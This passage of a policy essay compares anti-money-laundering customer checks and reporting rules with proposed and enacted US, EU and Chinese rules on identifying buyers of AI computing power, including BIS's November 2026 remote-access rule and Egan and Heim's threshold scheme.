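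The researchers also varied the customer at random. The control customer came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. A second came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Firms offered an anonymous company to the customer who looked corrupt 8.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the control. They offered one to the customer who looked like a terrorist financier 5.4% of the time, and fewer firms answered him at all. Quoting the international rule in the email did not make firms more likely to follow it. When the customer offered to pay extra for secrecy, fewer firms demanded certified documents, but fewer also offered complete anonymity.

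Firms in tax havens were better at identifying customers than firms in rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres to get an anonymous company, but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Supervision probably explains part of the difference. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents.

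The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their ownership rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches produced an anonymous company, up from 8.7% in the first round. The two rounds covered different pools of firms, so the rise may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of improvement. Public registers of company owners were a popular reform of the decade. Britain's listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", because nobody had to prove what they entered.

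For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts in the names of shell companies, some innocuous and some obviously risky. The banks showed little sensitivity to risk. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, had expressed a similar view in 2019, when he said that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate" and complained that the work too often became box-ticking.

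### How much criminal money the state recovers

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, judged the whole system by the share of criminal funds seized by or forfeited to governments, a measure *Uncomfortable truths?* had used earlier. According to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times what the state recovers.

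Nobody knows how much money criminals make, and Pol concedes that the data are poor and his findings not definitive. But even if criminals made only a tenth of the estimated amount, the rate would still be just 1%.

The rate leaves out effects that matter more. It does not count a dealer who gives up on banks and hides cash in a wall, or a conviction without a forfeiture. It is also close to useless for judging how well reporting works against terrorism. The 9/11 Commission's staff estimated that the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000. If a bank's report had stopped that plot, Pol's total would have risen by $10,000 at most.

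### Why banks report too much

The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for the flood of reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank spends money to check transactions and judges how likely each one is to be criminal. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and it has limited capacity to investigate. It fines the bank if a transaction the bank did not report is found to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

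In simplified form, the bank reports whenever

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the transaction is criminal and the authorities find out, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. The bank therefore files once p exceeds c/F, and a bigger fine makes it file on weaker suspicion.

Suppose a bank handles a million transactions, of which 100 are criminal. Its checks pick out 200 that look very odd, and 50 of these are criminal. Another 10,000 look slightly odd, and 40 of these are criminal. The other ten criminal transactions look ordinary. Filing a report costs $50, and for simplicity every missed crime eventually comes to light.

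If the fine is $1,000, not reporting a very odd transaction costs the bank $250 on average, and not reporting a slightly odd one costs $4. The bank files 200 reports, and a quarter of them identify a crime. If the fine rises to $100,000, not reporting a slightly odd transaction costs $400 on average, so the bank files 10,200 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred identifies a crime. Investigators who have time for only 200 reports and can't tell the strong ones from the weak would then catch about two criminals instead of 50.

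The bank also has less reason to spend money checking a transaction carefully if it is going to report it anyway. At the extreme, it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. Takáts suggested discouraging needless reports with lower fines or a fee for each report.

Real fines are large enough to worry a bank. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, in just three cases, including one against TD Bank. But in the model, all reports look alike to the government, while real ones contain names and a written explanation. An investigator who searches for a suspect can find a weak report from three years ago without reading the other ten million. More reports still mean more irrelevant matches, but dilution is probably milder than in the example.

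### Compliance spending and closed accounts

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed about 14,000 people on this work in 2017 and spent about $2.4 billion. Their software and staff produced around 16 million alerts, which led to about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. The banks therefore reviewed about 25 alerts for every report.

Small banks spend proportionally more on compliance. In a 2020 review of eleven banks, GAO found that direct compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, identifying customers accounted for 29% of the cost and reporting for 28%, so adopting only one of the two would still bring a substantial part of the cost. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, used several methods to assess the American system and judged it expensive and apparently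 "far from effective", though they acknowledged that effectiveness is hard to measure.

These rules also burden people outside the bank. A bank that fears a fine can drop a whole class of customers instead of checking them one by one, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money Somalis abroad sent to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction from an English court. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks on the American side of the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk.

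Banks weigh costs when they close accounts, just as they do when they over-report. If a customer brings in $500 a year and proper checks cost $2,000, the bank loses money by keeping even an honest customer. The 9/11 Commission staff also worried that banks with no reliable signs of terrorist financing might refuse customers because of their religion or nationality. A cloud company under a vague duty to spot dangerous AI projects might similarly refuse small foreign start-ups.

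### What the low figures leave out

Defenders of the system argue that its main benefit is the crime it prevents or makes harder, which doesn't appear in the figures. The 9/11 Commission staff, despite their doubts, thought that bank scrutiny forced terrorists and their sympathisers to raise and move money in secret, which made it costlier and riskier. They considered this deterrent significant, although nobody could meaningfully measure it. Similarly, officials at most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about cash reports and can give themselves away by trying to avoid them.

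This is plausible, but nobody can measure the benefit, and it could be small. Criminals may move to a less careful firm, as Ali did. He sent his first transfer to the hijackers through a Dubai exchange house that asked for identification, and the five later ones through another that didn't.

That first transfer also shows how records help after the fact. The exchange house had kept a copy of Ali's work ID and his phone number, which helped the FBI identify him and his aliases after the attacks. This came too late to save the victims, but it could still help investigators find out who else had been involved. For compute, a similar record could show who had trained a model that later caused harm.

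Defenders also say that reports can be valuable even if few are followed up, just as a fingerprint database can be useful even if few of its prints match a crime scene. GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to cash reports, and 60% responded. It estimated that 96% of agencies used the reports and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Reports can also be useful in bulk. Morrison Foerster describes a FinCEN analysis that used 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital-asset scams.

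However, the survey also found that an estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports in place of cash reports, and 64% could have done so just as efficiently. Investigators get the reports free, so they have little reason to ask whether the information is worth what banks spend on it. GAO calculated that adjusting the cash threshold for inflation would have cut each year's filings by at least 90%. A higher threshold might lose some useful information. In 46% of the investigations that IRS agents opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report below $20,000, though nobody has shown how many of those investigations needed it.

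### A few hundred very large purchases

Small payments account for most of the reports but not most of the money. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), banks filed only about 3% of the reports in one FinCEN analysis of suspected human smuggling, but those reports covered 61% of the suspicious dollars. A compute rule with a high threshold would likewise produce few reports, each covering a large sum. If there were a few hundred a year, a small office could read them all, and the shares of cash reports that go unopened would be a poor guide to how well the rule worked.

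The crying-wolf problem also shrinks when providers must report every purchase above a fixed size, because they don't have to judge which purchases are suspicious and have no reason to report smaller ones out of caution. The problem returns if they must also report anything suspicious or face heavy fines, because a large cloud company has many small customers it might report just to be safe.

Compliance costs would also be small relative to a large compute purchase. The 90-day training run in the first section's example would cost nearly $140 million. A $100,000 investigation of the customer would add less than 0.1% to that, whereas a $2,000 check can make a small bank account unprofitable. A provider would be very unlikely to drop such a large customer to avoid compliance costs, though it might still turn away smaller customers if the rule applied to them.

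The problem in the hijackers' case is harder to avoid. Ali's $70,000 transfer looked normal for a Dubai computer trader, and a very large order of computing power looks normal for an AI developer, so officials who received a report would still have to find out what the purchase was for.

The shell-company results would apply fully to compute sales. An anonymous company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, a trivial expense for a buyer who can afford a large training run. Compute would be easier to supervise in one respect, because a few large firms own most of the chips, whereas thousands of small firms sell companies online. But a cloud provider would have more to lose than a bank by questioning its customers. Turning away one doubtful developer could lose the provider $140 million in sales, while a bank loses little by turning away a doubtful small business.

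## What the law already asks of cloud and chip companies

Egan and Heim's scheme has never become law, but American regulators have proposed or adopted several parts of it. Most of these are export controls, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A company needs a licence from BIS before it sends a controlled item to certain countries or customers. An exporter therefore has to know its customer well enough to tell whether it needs a licence, rather than to notice unusual activity as a bank must.

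### When renting chips was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that export rules do not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Oregon without the chip leaving the United States. BIS also took the view that a foreign user could run software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

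The opinion became much more important in October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could now rent chips it was not allowed to buy, in a data centre in Virginia or Malaysia. The data centre's owner generally had no duty to find out who the customer was.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that borrowed heavily from banking rules and was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, directing the department to make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models in Executive Order 14110, of October 2023.

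Under the proposal, every American IaaS provider would have needed a written customer identification programme, a term taken from bank regulation. The provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account, and to identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. American customers would have been exempt, but providers would still have had to ask every customer enough questions to find out who was American.

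The provider would then have verified the customer's identity, with written procedures for cases where it couldn't, and kept the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use, compared with five years for banks. It would have certified its identification programme to the Commerce Department each year. Providers with a good programme against abuse of their servers could have applied for an exemption from the identification rules.

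The proposal also covered resellers, on which bank regulation offers little guidance. An American provider would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers ran identification programmes, give the department copies of those programmes on request, and stop dealing with any reseller that failed to comply. In effect, the provider would have supervised its own distributors, which is awkward because it loses sales whenever it finds a fault.

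Under the reporting half, the provider would have had 15 days to report any foreign customer's purchase that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. If the sale went through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider's report would have been due within 30 days. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations in the training run, the run's expected start and end dates, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft.

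This was closer to a threshold report than to a suspicious-transaction report, because the provider did not need to suspect the customer of anything. The proposal left the exact size of a "large" model to later notices. Until then, Executive Order 14110 counted a model as large if training it required more than 10^26 operations and was done on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

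The second part would have let a customer avoid the report by running fewer chips for longer. In the first section's example, 32,000 chips run for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. Their combined peak speed is 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, about a third of what the interim test required. The customer could have run them for another month, well past 10^26 operations, without meeting the test. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 such chips to be fast enough.

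The comment period closed in April 2024. That December, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), by the consultancy The Asia Group, said the Commerce Department might still update the proposal before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the identification requirements. It does not appear to have done so, and American cloud companies do not have to carry out the checks or file the reports. In 2024 California's legislature passed a version for customers of any nationality as part of a wider AI bill, but the governor vetoed it.

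### Data centres, foundries and the Diffusion Rule

While the cloud proposal stalled, BIS put more duties on the companies that make and receive chips. From 2 October 2024, operators of foreign data centres could apply for advance approval, which let them obtain American chips faster. BIS said its review might require detailed information about an operator's customers and security (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This gave operators a reason to identify their customers, but no general duty to do so. An operator that did not want to provide this information could instead have its suppliers apply for ordinary licences.

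In January 2025 BIS turned to foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and to the firms that package the finished chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that a sufficiently advanced chip is meant for a data centre and falls under the strictest controls. It can overcome that presumption if, for instance, BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

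A bank, by contrast, assumes a transaction is ordinary until it has reason to think otherwise, because it handles millions of payments and almost all of them are harmless. A foundry has few customers for its most advanced chips, so it can ask every one of them for proof. A cloud company can do the same with its largest customers, but not with the thousands who rent a few chips at a time.

The AI Diffusion Rule came out in the same week. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the weights, or learned numbers, of certain advanced models. Smaller orders had an exception. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, one final recipient could get chips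 totaling up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, in any number of shipments. That is about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips.

Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. The small-order exception is still worth a drafter's attention because it counted everything one recipient received in a year, so a buyer gained nothing by splitting an order.

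BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 on the cloud loophole. It warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers with military or weapons purposes. Commercial customers in China could still rent access to the chips.

### The customer checks behind a Chinese purchase

The first binding customer checks on people who use chips remotely came in a rule that eased exports to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200.

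An exporter must meet many conditions to get this treatment. The total processing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau must not exceed half that of the same product shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, and that no military user or other prohibited party will get remote access to them.

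The Chinese buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures on its own customers to keep out prohibited users. The exporter must describe those procedures to BIS and list any intended cloud customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to transfer the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it.

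However, the word "rigorous" comes from the rule's preamble. The regulation itself requires a description of the buyer's KYC procedures without specifying what they must contain. A US bank, by contrast, must obtain four specific pieces of information from an individual before opening an account. An exporter could therefore meet the requirement by describing weak checks, although BIS could then refuse the licence. BIS estimated that the whole change would lead to about 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application.

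BIS has no inspectors in a Chinese data centre, so it relies on information from the exporter, who relies on the buyer. The rule requires the exporter to list intended users before the sale, but does not require regular reports on who uses the chips afterwards. If the buyer takes on a new tenant two years later, BIS may not find out.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The main rule now in force closes much of the gap that the 2009 opinion left. BIS released it as an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule binds companies while the public is still commenting, in this case until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice.

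In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule themselves. The Treasury also oversees FinCEN, which collects reports from banks, but the rule relies mainly on a licence rather than similar reports.

According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre in any foreign country that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. The same applies to anyone who sends the chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within one. The foreign companies are those that have their headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent company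 is based there. Country Group D:5 is the list of places under a US arms embargo, and has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea.

The test depends on the parent company's nationality, so the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. Unlike the bank rule, which covers anyone who owns 25% or more, it does not require the supplier to name a human owner. But BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A Chinese parent could still hide behind an anonymous company, and the shell-company experiments suggest that a buyer could set up such a company without much trouble.

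Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately ignored the facts or avoided finding them out. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is Chinese and decides not to ask therefore risks being treated as knowing. This is still a higher threshold than the one for banks, which must report when they merely have reason to suspect. An exporter with a weak suspicion should make inquiries, but it can ship if they turn up nothing.

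If a foreign data centre starts supplying a significant volume of compute to such companies after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also applies if the chips are installed in a foreign-made server. Many export rules exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption here.

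Data centres that served these customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The rule also asserts that some earlier arrangements may not have been lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If BIS is right, an operator that applies now might give it evidence about those past arrangements, so some operators have a reason not to apply.

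BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because it says they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese-owned shopping site can therefore keep renting chips in Europe to rank its products. Those chips could also train a language model overnight, and a cloud company that doesn't look at its customers' code may not be able to tell.

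### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Under the rule, a volume of compute is significant when it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the total for all the controlled chips a customer can use. Earlier chip controls set a limit for each chip, which a buyer could get around by using a larger number of weaker chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials had this workaround in mind when they lowered the main single-chip limit in 2023.

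Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it takes the same number of chips to reach the threshold. The newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so it takes about 330 of them.

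This is a small installation by AI industry standards. At two dollars per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s for 90 days costs about $3.3 million, compared with nearly $140 million for the 32,000-chip run in the first section. At the same 40% utilisation, the chips would complete in a year just under 10^25 operations, the European figure for the most capable models. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

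The threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training runs. BIS designed it to keep a foreign rival from accumulating compute, and for that purpose ten Chinese companies with 760 chips each could matter as much as one with 7,600. Someone drafting rules for public oversight of the most powerful models would want a much higher threshold that applies to everyone.

### A data centre in Norway

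Nordlys Compute, a hypothetical company, runs 4,000 H100s in Norway. The German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker rents 500 of them to work on self-driving software. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is Chinese, but 500 chips come to only 7.9 million TPP, so Nordlys needs no licence.

Six months later the carmaker wants 300 more chips, and Nordlys has room only at its second site, in Sweden. Nordlys may now need a licence, depending on how it has connected the two sites. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which are sites networked so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Nordlys runs its sites that way, the customer has access to 800 chips, or 12.6 million TPP, and Nordlys must get a licence first. It doesn't need one if it runs the sites separately, because the 7.9 million TPP at one and the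 4.7 million at the other are then not added together.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves these customers from the rest, which shows how quickly a definition like this affects how companies build. It is harder to judge how well the definition covers a customer who deliberately splits a purchase.

Suppose instead that a second Chinese company, with no connection to the carmaker, rents the 300 chips. BIS describes the control in terms of access for "an entity", which suggests that each customer has its own total. But Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for what a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests one total for all of them. Nordlys needs a licence only on the second reading, and only if the sites are linked. The firm lists the threshold and how to calculate the total as key issues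 for public comment. Drafters of a similar rule should define whose use counts towards the total, since an operator with many small Chinese tenants could be far below the threshold on one reading and far above it on the other.

An American, French or Saudi developer could rent all 4,000 chips, or 100,000 if Nordlys had them, without triggering this part of the rule, and Nordlys would not have to tell anyone.

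### Five more countries and a monthly report

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which somebody passes the chips on to a forbidden destination. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

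The evidence of diversion is substantial but indirect. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their case comes from customs data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent, so a gap would appear if servers went to Malaysia and then on to China. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers contain AI chips because shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

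Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need the five-country licence as long as someone files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must file them. If an American cloud company fills a data centre in Malaysia, BIS will learn of it every month, even if nobody suspects anything. This is the nearest thing in current American law to a threshold report on compute, but it covers only the chips that arrive and doesn't show who rents them.

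Some companies have reacted by pulling out. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. This resembles de-risking in banking, but the rule was only two weeks old when these reports came out, and some of the companies may be waiting for licences.

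### Data centres inside the United States

The new rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas stays in the country, so a Chinese company in Shanghai can still rent it remotely. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud services without overturning it.

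Oddly, a data centre in Norway must therefore check whether its large customers are Chinese, while one in Texas has no equivalent duty. One reason to treat the two differently is that American officials can get a court order for records in Texas and could cut off the customer in an emergency. But a court order can't produce records that nobody collected, and the 2024 proposal would have required American providers to collect the right ones.

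The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could close the gap. It would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could directly regulate remote access to controlled chips, as well as their physical movement. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation. The bill would leave the details to regulation, so BIS could use its new power to require licences without requiring any reports.

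### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act puts the reporting duty on the developer. Since August 2025, a company whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The notice gives the Commission the figure that matters for public oversight, even when a company like Google trains on its own chips. But the Act does not require the cloud company to file a matching report, so the Commission has to rely on the developer to notify it and to do so honestly.

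Britain has no comparable duty on either side. Its cybersecurity rules require larger cloud companies to register with a regulator and report serious incidents in their own systems, such as a breach or a long outage. These reports do not cover what customers buy.

China has gone furthest on identification. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that offer cloud services, server hosting and several other internet services to obtain a customer's real identity before providing anything, and to refuse anyone who won't give it. The duty applies equally to a customer renting one small server and one renting 10,000 chips. The law is good evidence that cloud companies can routinely identify all their customers. It is less useful as a political model, because the Chinese state uses real-name rules to watch its citizens, and a democracy would have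 to justify asking so much of small customers who pose no risk.

### Identification, licensing and reporting

The rules fall into three types, although the January 2026 policy combines two of them.

| Rule | Type | Who must act | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Identification | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer opens an account | Apparently never finalised |
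| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Reporting | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | A foreign customer trains a large model | Dropped in effect when its parent order was revoked |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Licensing | Chip exporters | Exports to most of the world | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| China licence policy, January 2026 | Licensing and identification | Chip exporters, through the Chinese buyer | An application to sell H200-class chips | In effect |
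| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licensing | Exporters and foreign data centres | Over 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | In effect |
| Five-country rule, November 2026 | Licensing, or reporting for US-headquartered companies | Chip exporters | Any shipment of advanced chips | In effect |
| EU AI Act | Reporting | Model developers | A model passes 10^25 operations | In effect |
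| China's fraud law, 2022 | Identification | Cloud companies | Any customer | In effect |

Article 18 of the Terrorist Financing Convention pairs customer identification with a duty to report suspicions, but none of these rules includes a duty to report. American law now makes some suppliers investigate their customers, but they use the findings only to decide whether to apply for a licence. If Nordlys concludes that a new customer is a front for a Chinese military laboratory, it can turn the customer away, and the rule does not require it to tell BIS. The customer can then try another data centre, which has to investigate without Nordlys's findings. A bank in the same position would have to consider filing a report even though no money had moved, because FATF's standard covers attempted transactions.

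## Deciding who must report and who counts as the customer

An AI chip can pass through several firms before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia may sell it to a server maker, which sells the finished server to a cloud company. The cloud company installs the server in a leased building and rents it to a reseller, which rents it to a developer. If a law only required "the provider" to identify "the customer", Nvidia, the server maker and the cloud company could each check their immediate customer without anyone checking the developer.

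### What each firm in the chain knows

| Firm | What it knows about the buyer | What it knows about the use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Who placed the order, often a server maker | How many chips it shipped, and of what type |
| Server maker | The purchaser and a delivery address | How the new servers connect to one another |
| Data-centre landlord | The tenant on the lease | How much power the tenant draws |
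| Cloud company | The account holder, its payments and its log-in addresses | Chip-hours, type of cluster and changes over time |
| Reseller | Usually the actual user | Often little more than the bill |

Requiring chip designers to report has the advantage that there are few of them, and a designer can refuse to supply a bad buyer again. But a designer deals with the buyer only at the sale. Tom's Hardware notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers and shipped as complete systems.

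A server maker usually has a delivery address, but the servers can be sent elsewhere later. In March 2025 Singapore was investigating servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. The Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said his government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). A manufacturer would find it even harder to trace them because it has no police powers.

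A landlord leases space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own servers. It knows where the machines are, and the power contract limits how many chips the tenant can run. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, an 18-megawatt lease can power about 12,000 chips. But the landlord doesn't know who logs in to the chips or what those users compute.

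The cloud company knows the most about the customer, and it keeps learning for as long as the contract lasts. It can also shut off access at any time, an advantage Egan and Heim stress because a government cannot recall a chip after export. Reporting customers to the authorities would not be new to these companies because, as *Governing Through the Cloud* points out, laws already require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material. The main argument against binding cloud companies alone is that a customer could avoid the duty by buying its own chips.

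A sensible law would therefore require cloud companies to identify and report customers, and require less of the others. Chip and server sellers could report large deliveries, and landlords could give a tenant's name and power contract when officials ask. Officials could use these records to see which data centres should be reporting, though not to detect a training run.

The duty can leave out companies that only give customers access to a finished model. Sending questions to a chatbot uses a data centre's chips, but doesn't let the customer train a new model on them.

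### Resellers

A reseller is both a customer and a provider. It is often the only firm that knows the actual user, but it may prefer not to ask many questions. The 2024 cloud proposal would have made American providers police their foreign resellers. Egan and Heim suggest, more loosely, that providers should, where relevant, look into anyone who sublets their compute.

A narrower rule might work better. The cloud company could treat the reseller as its customer, but the reseller would have to name any user whose share could reach the threshold. For example, a reseller with 5,000 chips would have to name a developer that took 4,000 of them, but would probably have nobody to name if it spread the chips over 400 small firms.

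The law also needs a definition of "customer" that covers more than the company that signs the contract, since that company may be a front for others. In an ordinary sale, one company signs the contract, pays for the computing power and decides what runs on the chips. When different parties do these things, the provider should identify each of them.

### Developers that own their data centres

A duty that applies only when there is a customer would miss Google DeepMind, which trains models on Google's own chips. It would also favour the richest companies, since developers that rent computing power would face checks that those with their own data centres would avoid.

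Egan and Heim left this question open. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their own use and keep records, but expected that the government would need extra legal authority to bind these companies and hardware sellers. *Governing Through the Cloud* counts a company that supplies compute mainly to itself as a compute provider, so the company can't escape the rules by calling its use internal.

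Such a company would then report on itself. That could work for a threshold report, which is mostly a number. The company can count its own chip-hours, a senior officer can sign the total, and officials can compare it with chip deliveries and power contracts. A suspicious-transaction report makes much less sense, because a company planning something dangerous would be unlikely to report itself.

A drafter who wants public oversight could instead require every developer to notify the government, as the EU's AI Act does, and use the cloud company's report to check the figures from developers that rent computing power.

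### Egan and Heim's scheme

In October 2023, Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, then among the most capable models. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time. Under their proposal, the government would review the threshold regularly with industry, set rules for providers above it, create a unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, seek matching rules abroad and evaluate the results.

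A provider would apply the scheme to each customer in this order:

1. It adds up the customer's chip-hours and converts them into operations.
2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. It identifies the customer and its owners, and asks what the compute is for, before the customer crosses the threshold.
4. It cuts off a customer that reaches the threshold without completing these checks.
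5. It compares the customer with the government's "high-risk" profiles and reports a match.
6. It keeps watching for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

The warnings can leave providers little time to finish their checks. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer runs 32,000 chips, as in the first section's example. The 80% warning comes on day 72 of 90, so the provider has 18 days left. A fleet the size of OpenAI's could complete the same run in about forty hours, leaving only eight hours after the warning. Providers therefore have to check their largest customers before signing a contract. Egan and Heim think this is realistic because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team and the provider knows about them in advance.

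A customer might count as high-risk if it is on a government blacklist, has strong ties to a country of concern, has unclear funding, or requests far more compute than leading models typically need. A well-known American developer might meet none of these criteria, in which case the provider would keep a record of the customer but send the government nothing. The scheme would therefore provide weaker public oversight than requiring a report on every large run.

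Governments have adopted parts of the idea and abandoned others. President Biden's order, issued the same month as Egan and Heim's proposal and since revoked, went further by calling for reports on foreign customers whether or not they looked risky. Egan and Heim also expected a new federal register of company owners to help providers identify who owns shell companies, but the register no longer covers American companies.

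Export-control law now goes further than they proposed. They would have denied above-threshold compute only to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms that need a licence to receive specified American goods. The November 2026 rule limits large-scale access to compute abroad for any company headquartered in China or another listed country.

### Securing, record-keeping, verifying and enforcing

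*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with six others in March 2024, divides a provider's possible duties into four roles.

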